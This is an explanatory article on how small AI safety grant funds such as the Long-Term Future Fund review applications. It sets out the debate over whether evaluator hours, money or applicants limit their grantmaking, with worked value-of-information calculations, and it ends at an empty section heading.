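# Limited evaluation capacity at small-grant AI safety funders

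## How small AI safety funds review applications

AI safety is the field that works to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm, through technical research, policy work and training. Many people in the field depend on philanthropy, most of which goes to established organisations in large grants. A handful of small-grant funds give roughly $5,000 to $150,000 at a time to individuals and new projects. These funds have mostly relied on part-time fund managers, who evaluate applications and vote or decide on them, usually for a few hours a week alongside another job.

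People in the field disagree about whether that arrangement works. Some think the funds are short of evaluator hours, the total time that people able to judge applications spend doing so. Others think brief reviews by working researchers and organisers are about right for grants of this size. A third group worries more about whom the funds recruit as managers and how informally those managers decide. The best-documented example relevant to all three views is the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which ran from 2017 until August 2026.

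### Who gives small grants, and what people ask for

Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood Research, a safety research nonprofit, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, a large funder called Open Philanthropy until recently. That is more than the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) gave away in its entire history. The LTFF made more than 820 grants over nine years, totalling just under $35 million, according to EA Funds, the programme that ran it.

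The same comparison largely explains why large funders leave small grants to others. At the LTFF's average grant size in 2022–23, about $34,600, a grantmaker would have to approve about 1,040 grants to move $36 million, each with its own applicant, references and contract. When EA Funds launched the LTFF's successor, it similarly said that institutional funders work at a scale where evaluating small grants, or replying within weeks, is rarely practical. *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai*, from the organisers of an open funding platform, also says that smaller grants get the least attention from existing funders. Both groups were promoting their own remedy, but the calculation doesn't depend on their claims.

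The case for small grants is that large grants go to organisations that already exist, most of which started on small ones. The managers of EA Funds' new *Transformative AI Fund* write on its page that a first $25,000 can determine whether a pilot runs. They expect most grants to fall between $10,000 and $150,000, and few to exceed $300,000.

Applicants very often want money to pay for their time. The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund (2020) said that many of their grants to individuals paid for career transitions, such as retraining from one research field to another, or for one-off projects. The Long-Term Future Fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (2023) lists fictional requests blended from real applications. In these examples, a physics PhD student wants $7,500 to spend four months moving into AI safety. A recent master's graduate in machine learning wants $75,000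 for nine months of work with a senior researcher on safety evaluations. A governance researcher with legal training wants $2,500 for two weeks of work on antitrust law and AI safety. One of the larger requests is $120,000 for a researcher with a doctorate to spend a year developing a new approach to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained models.

The real grants are similar, though the largest are bigger. The managers later chose some to display on the ARM Fund's *Reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI* page, including $12,321 for a four-month research visit to Cambridge, $55,000 of computing power for experiments on debate between AI systems as a safety method, and $195,000 to start an interpretability company.

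Many technical requests belong to a research agenda, a line of research with its own questions and methods, such as interpretability or agent foundations (the theoretical study of what it is for a system to have beliefs and pursue goals). A fund manager has to judge the person, the plan and the agenda together, often with very little finished work as evidence. One of the LTFF's fictional applicants has a computer science doctorate, achieved little with an earlier safety grant for retraining, and wants $85,000 to switch to agent foundations.

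### One application, from arrival to payment

The AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund) grew out of the LTFF in December 2023, with a narrower focus on AI. Its *Our grantmaking process* page sets out each step, and they closely match those the LTFF described a few months earlier.

The fund first assigns the application to a principal investigator (PI), the fund manager who investigates it. The PI weighs the likely benefits, the drawbacks and the cost. The fund's managers say they look for a theory of change (a concrete account of how the work would reduce risk) and a track record, though not necessarily one in AI safety. They ask what extra money would add, since a researcher who does good work on $100,000 may have no use for millions. They accept a high chance of failure if success would be very valuable, and they count it in a grant's favor if it would teach funders about a new kind of project.

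The PI also considers whether the grant could do harm. A venture capitalist who backs a bad company loses only the investment, but a bad safety grant can leave the world worse off, for example by speeding up AI progress or making a dangerous product look safe. The PI writes an assessment and scores the application from −5 to +5, with negative scores included because of this risk.

The fund then invites other managers to read the application and the PI's assessment and give their own scores. It approves the application if the average score is above a threshold, which the ARM Fund expects to set between 2.5 and 3.

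Suppose the PI gives the graduate +4, and two colleagues give +3 and +1. The average is about 2.67, so the graduate is funded if the threshold is 2.5 and rejected if it is 3. If the colleague who gave +1 had given +2, the average would have been exactly 3. If that colleague had not voted, it would have been 3.5, above any threshold in the range. When three people score an application, a one-point change by one of them moves the average by a third of a point, compared with a full point when there is only one scorer. No one holds a formal veto, but one strong objection can be enough for a rejection. For example, scores of +4, +4 and −1 average 2.33, and the application fails.

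The three scores are also not independent, because the colleagues see the PI's assessment before they vote. If the PI has missed a flaw in the plan or misread a reference, the other two may well repeat the mistake, and averaging the scores will not remove it. Each colleague could instead start from the raw application, but would then have to repeat much of the investigation, which is the work the current arrangement avoids.

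The threshold is how a fund applies what grantmakers call the funding bar, the lowest expected value per dollar at which it will make a grant. A larger budget lowers it. Caleb Parikh of EA Funds ranked the LTFF's last six months of applications by average score and added up their costs from the top down. A six-month budget of about $5 million would fund applications down to a score of 2.5, and $7.5 million would fund them down to 2.0, he and his colleague Linch Zhang explained in the 2023 post. The bar was 2.0 until November 2022 and 2.5 until July 2023. By August it was 2.9, because donations had fallen while applications had not.

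Those figures imply that many applications score close to the funding bar. Requests scoring between 2.0 and 2.5 totalled about $2.5 million in a half-year, or some seventy grants at the average size. A manager who habitually scored half a point too high or too low could therefore change the outcome for many applicants. Zhang described a typical applicant for a marginal grant (one whose expected value is close to the bar) as a student at or recent graduate of a leading university, with some evidence of interest and above-average ability, who asks for a stipend of six to twelve months to pursue a project that a mentor likes but the fund's managers do not. He put the median application of this kind a little below 2.5 and just above 2.0, so the fund would have approved it in early 2022 but rejected the same application a year later.

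Managers at the Long-Term Future Fund used scores mainly to express how likely a grant was to clear the bar, and scored carelessly when the answer was obvious. A +4 therefore does not mean that a grant is twice as valuable as a +2. This approach makes sense because the value of information, which is the expected gain from learning more before deciding, is close to zero when nothing reviewers could plausibly learn would change the decision. An extra hour of review is more useful for applications near the bar. The weak point is the first glance, when managers have to separate the obvious cases from the rest correctly.

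Approved applications go on to reviewers with other expertise, chiefly in charity law, who pass nearly all of them. The applicant then signs the paperwork and gets the money. At the LTFF, at least, some legal filtering also happened earlier, before anyone scored the application, so the high pass rate understates the law's influence on what the fund supported. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026), the fund's closing notice, reports that many of the most exciting grants were also the most legally awkward, including grants to individuals, to companies and to work close to policy advocacy. Over time, its author had begun to consider only grants that the host charity could comfortably handle.

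### The Long-Term Future Fund, 2017–2026

The LTFF was one of the EA Funds, which are now part of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. The fund's "long-term future" remit covered pandemics and other global catastrophes as well as AI, but in practice it came to focus mostly on AI. When it started, few other funders made grants in the area.

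In its early years, the Long-Term Future Fund reviewed applications in rounds. For the spring 2019 round, it took applications for about a month, then reopened for two weeks after an unexpected donation of about $715,000. The managers decided by a mixture of independent voting and discussion (Long-Term Future Fund, 2019) and sent their recommendations to CEA for legal checks. By mid-2020, the fund ran three rounds a year, with about fifty applications in each, and had five managers, whom it described as volunteers. In the fund's December 2020 question session, two of them said that this light review was good for small grants but could not hold a large organisation to account.

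Asya Bergal, who had joined the Long-Term Future Fund as a manager in 2020, took over as chair in February 2021. She replaced the rounds with rolling applications and stopped requiring a public report on every grant. The number of applications rose steeply, and Bergal (2023), in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, credited both changes with bringing in good grants that the fund would otherwise have missed.

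| | 2020 | March 2022 to March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 211 | 878 |
| Grants | 34 | 263 |
| Share approved | 16% | 30% |
| Total granted | about $1.3M | about $9.1M |
| Average grant | about $38,000 | about $34,600 |

Applications had roughly quadrupled and the number of grants had risen nearly eightfold, while the average grant size had barely changed. Those roughly thirteen months account for almost a third of all grants the LTFF ever made. The higher approval rate could reflect better applicants or more lenient reviewing, and the totals can't show which. Bergal saw no particular reason to think the quality of decisions had fallen, and her colleagues reported unusually strong applications in 2023.

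Staffing did not keep pace. Managers generally worked 3 to 10 hours a week, and Bergal suspected that their hours were falling. The fund asked for at least 5 hours and often got less, even though by then it offered pay, which some managers declined. One full-time equivalent (FTE) is about 1,800 hours of work a year, so each manager contributed between a twelfth and a bit more than a quarter of an FTE. Ten such managers would equal between one and three full-time people. EA Funds, which also ran other funds, had one full-time employee, Parikh.

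Managers also kept leaving, mostly to concentrate on their main work. Matt Wage and Helen Toner left during Bergal's time as chair, and Adam Gleave, Evan Hubinger and Becca Kagan joined as permanent managers and later left. Guest managers filled some of the gaps. New managers saved Bergal time but also took some up, because she found that she had to spend longer on an application when its PI had less experience.

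By 2023 the fund rarely used the collective scoring in its official description. For most applications, one manager did the review and the chair, Bergal, gave it a second look. Bergal wrote that the culture had gone from "lively epistemic forum" to "solitary grantmaking machine". The arrangement had also made her a bottleneck, because she assigned applications, tracked deadlines and checked other people's conclusions while also holding a job at Open Philanthropy.

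Rolling applications had made this harder. Under the old system, managers could set aside a busy fortnight three times a year, but now every applicant had a separate deadline. Then in November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and so did its philanthropic foundation, a major source of grants. More people applied to the LTFF, and each decision mattered more because there was less money elsewhere. From January 2022 to April 2023, the median applicant waited 29 days for an answer. The mean over the fund's whole history was 54 days, which Bergal called very unstable. When the mean is that far above the median, it is usually because a minority waited a very long time, and she acknowledged that some applicants had.

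Bergal stepped down that year. The remedies she listed included more managers, a full-time chair, a return to funding rounds, and splitting the fund into independent grantmakers. In October 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) advertised for a full-time chair to handle strategy, fundraising and management as well as grant evaluation. The ARM Fund launched in December with a team drawn largely from the LTFF. By 2026 Parikh was running both funds.

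The LTFF closed on 11 August 2026. According to the closure notice, this was partly because other funders now ran high-volume programmes for technical research, policy and career transitions. The managers also had other work that seemed more valuable to them, and they were tired of the legal friction. The notice's author doubted that evaluator hours were the main obstacle to spending much larger sums well. The managers chose not to hand the name to a new team. The author argued that the LTFF's record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people, and that a new team ought to earn its own.

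The fund had about $3.7 million left. Some $2.8 million was for existing applicants and similar projects. The outgoing managers still made those decisions, mainly through a new platform, Lightcone Commons. The other $0.9 million or so was a seed grant for the Transformative AI Fund, the successor at EA Funds. Applicants who had agreed to share their applications with other funders did not need to start again, because the managers passed those applications on to Lightcone Commons.

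### Other ways of deciding

The Transformative AI Fund still uses an open application form, but a full-time team handles the applications. Like the LTFF, it mostly does passive grantmaking, which means judging the applications that arrive. Active grantmaking means finding founders and creating projects to fund.

A regrantor is a person with a budget to make grants on their own judgement, usually without a committee vote. The main example in AI safety is Manifund, where 22 regrantors had made 331 grants worth $5.1 million by mid-2026, according to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*. The average grant was about $15,000, less than half the LTFF's average.

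In the S-process, several evaluators rank projects, funders choose which evaluators to follow, and software calculates the grants. The "S" stands for "simulation" because funders can try out many ways of delegating their money before they commit to one (Survival and Flourishing Fund, *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2025). Lightcone Commons opened a version of this method to a wider set of funders in summer 2026. In *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka (2026) expected these funders to give away $15 million to $25 million in the first round. Lightcone Commons had decided its grants by November.

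## The case that evaluator time is the main shortage

Much of the work of evaluating a grant is the same whatever its size, and a first-time applicant for $20,000 usually has less of a track record to assess than an organisation asking for $2 million. When few people can do this work, they have good reason to spend their time on the larger applications. Those who think evaluator time is the main shortage therefore expect small grants to suffer first.

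Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient Giving, told potential recruits in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) that a new grantmaker there would probably move more than $30 million in the first year. Over 1,800 working hours, that is about $16,700 an hour. At that rate, the LTFF's average grant of $34,600 justifies about two hours of work. Because the LTFF approved about 30% of applications, those two hours have to cover about three applications, at roughly 40 minutes each. This calculation assumes that a dollar does as much good in a large grant as in a small one. A funder who accepts that assumption will turn small applicants away even when some of them are good.

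The *Request for Proposals* for Coefficient Giving's AI governance programme advised that projects costing less than $200,000 a year should ideally seek funding elsewhere, but could apply if other funders had rejected them. On 25 January 2026, Coefficient Giving closed the programme to all applicants so that staff could spend more time finding and filling gaps in the field. Muehlhauser wrote that he would rather have had enough staff to do both. The closure removed a fallback for small governance projects while Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, was planning to give away more money than ever.

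### Hours that the LTFF could not buy

Small-grant funds had to find their own evaluator time. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, Asya Bergal blamed the LTFF's difficulties largely on its structure. The managers had main jobs elsewhere and no boss at the fund, so she could not count on anyone, herself included, to work steady hours or track the separate deadlines that rolling applications created.

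Bergal (2023) reported that applications averaged 35 a month in late 2021, 69 in 2022 and 90 in early 2023. The fund had about five managers at any one time, according to *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now* (Linch Zhang and Caleb Parikh, 2023). If each worked the five hours a week that the fund asked for, together they had about 108 hours a month. That would be about three hours per application in late 2021 and a little over one by early 2023, including references, correspondence and the chair's second look. The real figures varied with the number of managers, and a hopeless application takes only minutes, but the average time available per application clearly fell.

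Applicants noticed this mostly as delay. Many could tolerate the typical wait of about a month, but an applicant with a job offer or a fixed start date may not be able to. Bergal changed the application form to warn people that the fund might miss their deadline, and pushed managers to deal first with applications that looked promising at a quick glance. Less visibly, the fund leaned towards supporting individuals because new organisations and unfamiliar theories of change took particularly long to evaluate, according to a former LTFF manager who replied to her post.

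More evaluator hours would have cost the LTFF little, but it struggled to find people to work them. Zhang and Parikh gave the rate for managers as $60 an hour. At that rate, another five managers working five hours a week would have cost about $78,000 a year, less than 1% of the $9.1 million that the fund granted in the year or so to March 2023. Recruiting was especially hard in technical alignment, where the people the fund wanted preferred to do their own research. Bergal said she was not a great recruiter, because she wasn't convinced that people doing good research should take on a second job as fund managers.

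She had also tried lowering the standard for new managers, but concluded that this made her own bottleneck worse. Weaker evaluators sometimes wanted to reject an application she thought was very good, or missed something that made a grant look bad. She could not tell from their summaries when this had happened, so she felt she had to read the full application herself. Applications handled by the newest managers took her longest.

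Suppose a chair has ten hours a week for checking other people's recommendations. If a veteran's recommendation takes 15 minutes to check, the fund can decide 40 applications a week. If a newcomer's takes an hour, the fund can decide only ten, however many newcomers it hires. The LTFF was receiving about 21 applications a week in early 2023. At that rate, a fund staffed by veterans would keep up easily, but one staffed by newcomers would fall further behind every week until they learned the job.

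One reader suggested getting around this by letting junior managers approve grants alone when they rate the risk of harm as low. Elsewhere in the same discussion, Parikh remarked that quite a few grants look marginal to some managers but harmful to others, particularly the more experienced ones. If so, a junior manager's risk rating is among the judgments that most need checking.

Some evidence, however, suggests that junior staff can do part of the evaluation. SoGive, a charity research group, used junior staff for much of the work in its grants programme, and one team member reported that senior colleagues rarely wanted to revive an application that a junior wanted to reject. The programme had only 26 applicants and gave out about $300,000, so it is weak evidence about a fund with close to a thousand applications a year. Still, Bergal herself was unsure how much worse decisions would get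 with less expert managers, and thought that some arrangement using them might be worth the loss in quality.

### The shortage in 2026

By 2026, full-time grantmakers at much larger funders were making the same complaint. Julian Hazell had just spent two and a half years on Coefficient Giving's AI governance team when he wrote *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (2026). He estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people worldwide were investigating and recommending AI safety grants, or 70 to 90 including programme leaders, advisers and similar roles. He had low confidence in this estimate, which took him 20 minutes.

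Staff numbers have grown, but more slowly than funding. Hazell estimated from old copies of Coefficient's team page that its programme staff grew by a factor of 2 to 2.5 between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* (2026) reports that Coefficient gave over $400 million to AI safety in 2025 and planned to give over $1 billion in 2026, which would be about as much growth in one year as its staff had in three.

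Hazell's most direct evidence is that he regularly saw proposals that were plausibly above the funding bar rejected or left too long in the queue, mainly because nobody had time to evaluate them properly. He gave no count, and without a proper evaluation he couldn't be sure that they met the bar. 80,000 Hours adds an example from Catherine Brewer, a Coefficient grantmaker, about two researchers who were leaving a major AI lab to start an organisation. Both had other offers, and she thought a slower decision would probably have lost them.

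All three sources have an interest in the conclusion. Hazell and Muehlhauser were encouraging people to become grantmakers, and 80,000 Hours, a careers adviser, gets most of its funding from Coefficient. But people running small programmes, with no staff to recruit, describe something similar. The blogger Scott Alexander runs a grants programme that received 654 applications in 2025 and funded 42. In *ACX Grants Results 2025* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025), he told rejected applicants that many of them had great ideas, and that he had declined some because he could not evaluate them in enough depth to feel comfortable. He also cited conflicts of interest and a lack of money.

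*We're building grantmaking.ai* (2026) argues that small projects lose the most, because established funders suit larger grants, repeat grantees and people already in their networks. This leaves out many independent researchers and early projects. A new funder who wants to help them has to start from nothing, because experienced grantmakers share their views of applicants only in private conversations. On this account, the field also wastes some evaluator time because several funders investigate the same person separately. Grantmaking.ai is an open funding platform whose remedy is a public database, so its founders naturally stress the part of the problem that a database could fix.

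### Are there really too few evaluators?

Some readers of Muehlhauser's post doubted the premise. Marcus Abramovitch estimated that about 1,400 people worked full-time on AI safety and about 50 were full-time grantmakers, or 28 workers for each grantmaker. If an average organisation has ten people, each grantmaker would cover about three organisations. Many of the 1,400 work at AI companies or in government and need no grant, and he expected that renewing a well-known organisation's grant would take little effort.

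A Coefficient grantmaker replied that 1,400 was probably too low, and that the relevant people are those who could work on AI safety if someone funded them. The grantmaker added that renewals often involve advice on strategy and hiring, and that creating a new organisation takes far more time than approving an existing one. Abramovitch was unconvinced. He answered that almost anyone could work on AI safety if funded, and that if there is more money than there are projects to spend it on, perhaps some grantmakers should run projects instead.

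For small grants, the ratio depends heavily on how the 28 people get their money. If they all work for one organisation, one grant decision covers them all. If they are independent researchers on six-month stipends, they need 56 grants a year, which at the LTFF's approval rate means about 187 applications. Evaluating these would take 560 hours at three hours each, or just under a third of one full-time person's year, and the whole year at ten hours each.

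Abramovitch has a point about the field as a whole, since fifty full-time grantmakers could review a great many small applications if that were their job. But most of them work for funders that prefer larger grants, and Hazell guessed that he spent a third of his time at Coefficient on things other than grantmaking. Small-grant applicants can therefore face a severe shortage of evaluator hours even if the field has enough grantmakers in total.

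Alexander raised a different difficulty, based on the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which hires temporary evaluators, sometimes including him, to spend a month or two looking into applicants and direct millions of dollars. He argued that if this works, Coefficient could do the same, and if it does harm, the fund should stop. He also named five organisations that he thought could each make good use of another $10 million.

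Muehlhauser gave several reasons why a good organisation might still want money. It may be trying to reduce its dependence on Coefficient, or its next project may fall below Coefficient's bar. Coefficient may also have funded it recently and be unable to recheck its needs every few months, or may have it waiting in a queue. Only the last two reasons result from a shortage of staff time. He also said most of the new staff on his team would work on strategy and on finding founders, which takes much more time than responding to applications.

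That last reply is a good deal weaker for small-grant funds, which mostly respond to applications. If temporary evaluators can handle that work, a small fund could hire some. But many of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grantees had already received money from Coefficient, so its evaluators could often start from an organisation's track record. Even then, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) wrote in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that he had worked well beyond the required hours as an evaluator and still could not seriously investigate every promising application, so he relied on heuristics. An evaluator would have much less information to apply such heuristics to when a graduate asks for a first grant.

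Muehlhauser wrote that Coefficient extended its application deadline that May because it had too few applicants. A commenter later posted what they said was its rejection email, which put the total at more than 1,500. When another reader asked why Coefficient did not simply hire the runner-up, Muehlhauser said that it had a high bar for fit, partly because managers' time was scarce. This is Bergal's problem at a much larger funder. Hazell said that managers can review a new researcher's work before it goes anywhere, but that busy managers may find it hard to check a grantmaker's judgement quickly. Both accounts point to a shortage of people whose recommendations need little checking, which is narrower than a shortage of hours. There is a separate dispute about whether funders set that standard too high or look for such people in too small a pool.

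### When money or applicants run short

In August 2023, the LTFF's shortage of money was a more immediate problem than its shortage of evaluator time. Zhang and Parikh wanted the fund to grant about $1 million a month. They expected it to receive about $700,000 in donations over the next six months, or $2.1 million with matching funds from Open Philanthropy, but planned spending was $6.2 million.

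Managers had already looked at grants they could not afford to make. Oliver Habryka wrote that a lack of money was blocking a set of applications he could evaluate fairly directly and thought were solid. Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher who had just reviewed a batch, wanted to fund between a third and a half of it, far more than the fund's budget allowed. These projects needed money rather than more review, and an extra $50,000 would have paid for some of them. This episode is hard to reconcile with the claim that evaluator time is always the main limit, and appealing to hidden hours of work does not explain it.

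The fund was also short of time. Answers were still slow, rejected applicants generally got no feedback, and Zhang and Parikh hoped to double the number of managers. More managers would have brought faster answers and perhaps better choices, but few additional grants. By 13 September, however, donations and matching had brought in about $3.3 million, and Zhang no longer considered the fund very short of money for the next six months, although it could still spend only about $550,000 a month.

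Three years later, when EA Funds announced the Transformative AI Fund, its complaint was about applicants. It wrote that the field lacked organisations and that good founders were hard to find. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, Parikh similarly described evaluator hours as scarce, but he was writing about how to distribute billions of dollars. He also said that dedicated staff were a great help in getting through small grants.

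Aaron Scher, commenting on Muehlhauser's post, argued that if money is plentiful and strong applicants are few, more reviewers would have little to do. Extra grantmakers would help only if they could go out and create good projects, and he had not seen strong enough evidence that they can. Muehlhauser thought that time spent searching does turn up founders and that much of Coefficient's success in starting new projects had come from people outside its usual networks, but he named no cases that a reader could check.

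EA Funds has a reply that suits small grants better. Months of uncertain fundraising can deter people with safe jobs from trying to start something, so a fund that answers quickly and reliably may get more good applicants. If so, a shortage of evaluator hours can look like a shortage of founders, because people who expect a slow answer don't apply. This is plausible, but nobody has measured the effect, and a fund could use the same argument to excuse almost any lack of good applications. Mowshowitz's experience also counts against a general shortage of good applicants. He struggled to find worthy applicants in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2021 round, but found an abundance in 2024 and even more in 2025.

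The balance may shift again soon. Anthropic's stock market listing has made many of its employees rich, but KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) reported that many of them cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. If they then give as much as people hope, small funds may have far more money than they can review applications for. But Austin Chen asked in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026) how exposed the field's funders are to a crash in AI companies' valuations. A crash could leave small funds short of money, as the LTFF was in August 2023.

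### How to tell which shortage binds

A shortage limits a fund's grantmaking if relieving it alone would lead to more good grants. Each of the three possible shortages shows up differently in a fund's records.

| Main limit | Money | Applications not properly reviewed | Applications reviewed and rejected | Effect of one more experienced manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator hours | Unspent | Include good ones that waited too long or failed at a glance | Mostly weak | More good grants at the same bar |
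| Money | Nearly all committed | May or may not include good ones | Include many that would have passed with a larger budget | Faster answers and better choices, but few extra grants |
| Applicants | Unspent | Few good ones | Mostly weak | Little, unless the manager finds new founders |

The LTFF in August 2023 matches the second row. The $3.7 million it had left at closure is harder to classify, because a shortage of evaluator hours, a shortage of applicants, or managers' decision to leave would each leave money unspent. Long waits are also ambiguous, since a fund can be slow to reject people it would never have funded.

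A fund could test whether it is short of evaluator time, rather than money or applicants, by taking a random sample of applications that managers rejected at a glance or that lapsed while waiting. Experienced managers would review them in full against the same bar, without knowing what happened the first time. Suppose they spent three hours on each of 100 applications. At the LTFF's old rate of $60 an hour, this would cost $18,000. If five cleared the bar, the fund would have paid $3,600 to find each missed grant, about a tenth of the cost of an average grant, and more evaluator hours would be well worth buying. If none did, missed grants would probably make up no more than about 3% of such applications, and the fund would do better to look for money or applicants.

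## The case for brief reviews by people who mostly do other work

Rereading rejected applications is only worthwhile if careful reading sometimes changes the decision. In *Some unfun lessons I learned as a junior grantmaker*, Linch Zhang (2022) guessed that it rarely does, and concluded that most grantmakers should spend little time on any one application. By then he had been a part-time guest manager at the LTFF for about four months. He said his lessons came mostly from senior grantmakers and from thinking the problem through, rather than from seeing how his own grants turned out.

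### Which applications repay study

Zhang argues that extra hours spent on a clearly good or clearly bad application are wasted, because the good one will be funded anyway and the bad one won't. A few marginal applications might turn out to be very good or very bad, and the manager can't tell which. But Zhang thought most marginal applications were just unexciting, and more work on those would only show whether they fall slightly above or slightly below the funding bar. A wrong decision on an unexciting grant does little harm, because money spent slightly below the bar does nearly as much good as money spent at it.

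Even when a grant might be very good or very bad, studying it is worthwhile only if study can settle which it is, and he thought it usually couldn't. He didn't explain why in detail, but another of his observations suggests a reason. When LTFF managers rejected a project they had seriously considered, it was mostly because they doubted the applicant or the applicant's fit with the project. A manager can check a budget by reading for longer, but it may be impossible to tell whether a physics student will make a good safety researcher until the student has tried.

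The conclusion also depends on three premises, which Zhang stated himself. The best grants must be much better than the marginal ones, managers must be very busy, and they must have something better to do with a spare hour than evaluate another application. He supported the first premise by quoting a grantmaker who thought that the top tenth of their grants did at least ten times as much good per dollar as the bottom tenth. He suggested that managers could use the hour to look for people to fund, propose projects to them, advise the best grantees, or return to their own research. Without such alternatives, managers might as well spend the time on longer reviews.

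*Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker*, a post of advice to a new grantmaker, gives an example that measures value in money spent at the funding bar. Finding a project ten times as good as the bar and moving $1 million to it gains $9 million. Getting funding for a $1 million project that is 1.5 times as good as the bar, or stopping one that is half as good, gains $500,000. One exceptional find is worth 18 correct decisions near the bar. The example leaves out how long each takes, and the author warns that many of the post's claims come from reasoning rather than experience.

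The LTFF already varied its effort in roughly the way Zhang recommended. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2023) said in *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* that two or three people typically rated each application. Daniel Eth, one of the managers, added that more people tended to rate grants that were near the threshold, were larger, or had more potential to do good or harm.

### What an hour of review is worth

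A value-of-information calculation for a $40,000 grant, which is close to the LTFF's average, can show how far this argument goes. The grant's value per dollar relative to the bar is −1 if it achieves nothing, 0 if it is exactly at the bar, and +1 if it is twice as good as the bar. After a first reading, the manager's best estimate of this value is m. The true value follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) around m with a standard deviation of 0.5, so it lies within 0.5 of m about two times in three. Five hours of review resolve half the variance (the square of the standard deviation). These numbers are illustrative, since no fund has measured them.

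Without a review, the manager approves the grant if m is above 0. With a review, the manager forms a new estimate and approves the grant if that is above 0. Beforehand, the manager doesn't know what the new estimate will be, but it too follows a normal distribution around m, with a standard deviation s of 0.5 × √0.5, or about 0.354. The review helps only when the new estimate lands on the other side of the bar from the old one. Averaging over all the possible results gives its expected value, V:

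V = G × s × [φ(d) − d × (1 − Φ(d))], where d = |m| ÷ s

G is the size of the grant, φ(d) is the height of the standard bell curve at d, and 1 − Φ(d) is the area under the curve beyond d. The expression in brackets is called the unit normal loss integral. *Closed-Form Solution of the Unit Normal Loss Integral in 2 Dimensions* (Lee, Gustafson and Sadatsafavi, 2023) traces it to Raiffa and Schlaifer's work in the 1960s.

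If the manager expects a grant to be exactly at the bar, d is 0 and the bracket is about 0.399. The review is then worth $40,000 × 0.354 × 0.399, or about $5,600, which is $1,100 an hour. It does as much good as giving the fund another $5,600 to spend at the bar. If the first estimate is 0.75 above the bar, d is about 2.12 and the bracket is 0.0061, so the same five hours are worth about $86, or $17 an hour. The same is true of an application that looks 0.75 below the bar.

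| Distance of first estimate from the bar | Five hours on a $40,000 grant | Per hour | Five hours on a $1M grant | Per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $5,600 | $1,100 | $141,000 | $28,000 |
| 0.25 | $2,000 | $400 | $50,000 | $10,000 |
| 0.5 | $500 | $100 | $12,600 | $2,500 |
| 0.75 | $86 | $17 | $2,200 | $430 |

The calculation supports Zhang on the clear cases. At the LTFF's rate of $60 an hour, a five-hour review costs $300, which is worth spending on a $40,000 grant only if the first estimate is within about 0.58 of the bar. For a $1 million grant, the review would be worth its cost at every distance in the table.

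His claim about marginal grants is harder to defend on these numbers, because $1,100 an hour is much more than $60. But unexciting grants may vary less than the model assumes. With a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 0.5, five hours on a $40,000 grant at the bar are worth about $1,100 in total, or a little over $200 an hour. That is still well above what the fund paid its managers. Zhang accepted that an extra hour might improve the use of thousands of dollars and still not be worthwhile, because the manager could do something even more valuable. For grants at the bar, his case depends almost entirely on the value of what managers would otherwise do.

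Suppose managers used the time saved on reviews to look for exceptional projects. A $40,000 grant that is ten times as good as the bar adds $360,000 more value than a grant at the bar, so searching beats even the most valuable five-hour reviews if a manager finds one such project for every 320 hours of looking. That is more than a year's work for someone who works five hours a week. This rate may well be achievable, but grantmakers haven't published figures on how long they took to find their projects. The LTFF did little if any searching in 2023, as Lawrence Chan said in the September 2023 question session, so the time saved presumably went to the managers' main jobs. That could have been a very good use of it, but the tenfold example doesn't show that it was.

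A better argument for brief reviews is that the first hour is usually the most useful. Suppose each hour provides an independent and equally informative piece of evidence, and five hours still resolve half the variance. For a $40,000 grant at the bar, the first hour is then worth about $3,300 and the fifth about $320. Another five hours would add about $870 in total. A manager whose time is worth $500 an hour should stop after three hours, about as long as small-grant funds have tended to spend. On a $1 million grant at the bar, the same manager should continue for about 28 hours. So a few hours can be the right amount of review for a small grant even when the decision is a toss-up.

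### Grants that could do harm

The model uses a bell curve, which makes disasters very unlikely. For a grant that looks 0.75 above the bar, the model's chance of net harm is about 1 in 4,300, which is far too low for AI safety grants.

Suppose instead that the same $40,000 grant has a 5% chance of doing damage equivalent to losing $400,000, and is otherwise 0.75 above the bar on average. The expected gain is 95% of $30,000 minus 5% of $400,000, or $8,500, so a manager who has only skimmed the application would still approve it. If a five-hour review catches half of the harmful cases and raises no false alarms, it saves an average of $10,000, or $2,000 an hour, which is more than a hundred times the figure without the risk of harm.

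A smaller grant does not necessarily do less damage. A $10,000 grant with a 1% chance of doing the same $400,000 of damage would still look worth funding, and the same review would be worth $2,000, or a fifth of the grant. A fund that sets review time by grant size alone will spend too little time reviewing small grants with serious risks.

Zhang thought that grants which might be very good or very bad could deserve detailed study. *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* likewise recommends making grants after little investigation only where the worst outcome is wasted money. But someone has to notice the risk during the quick first reading, and less experienced managers may miss it.

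One safeguard is to ask other funders about a project. If they could have funded it and didn't, they may know something the manager doesn't. Messaging one of them takes minutes and may reveal more than several hours studying the application, although they won't always be free to explain their reasons.

### Practitioners or full-time grantmakers?

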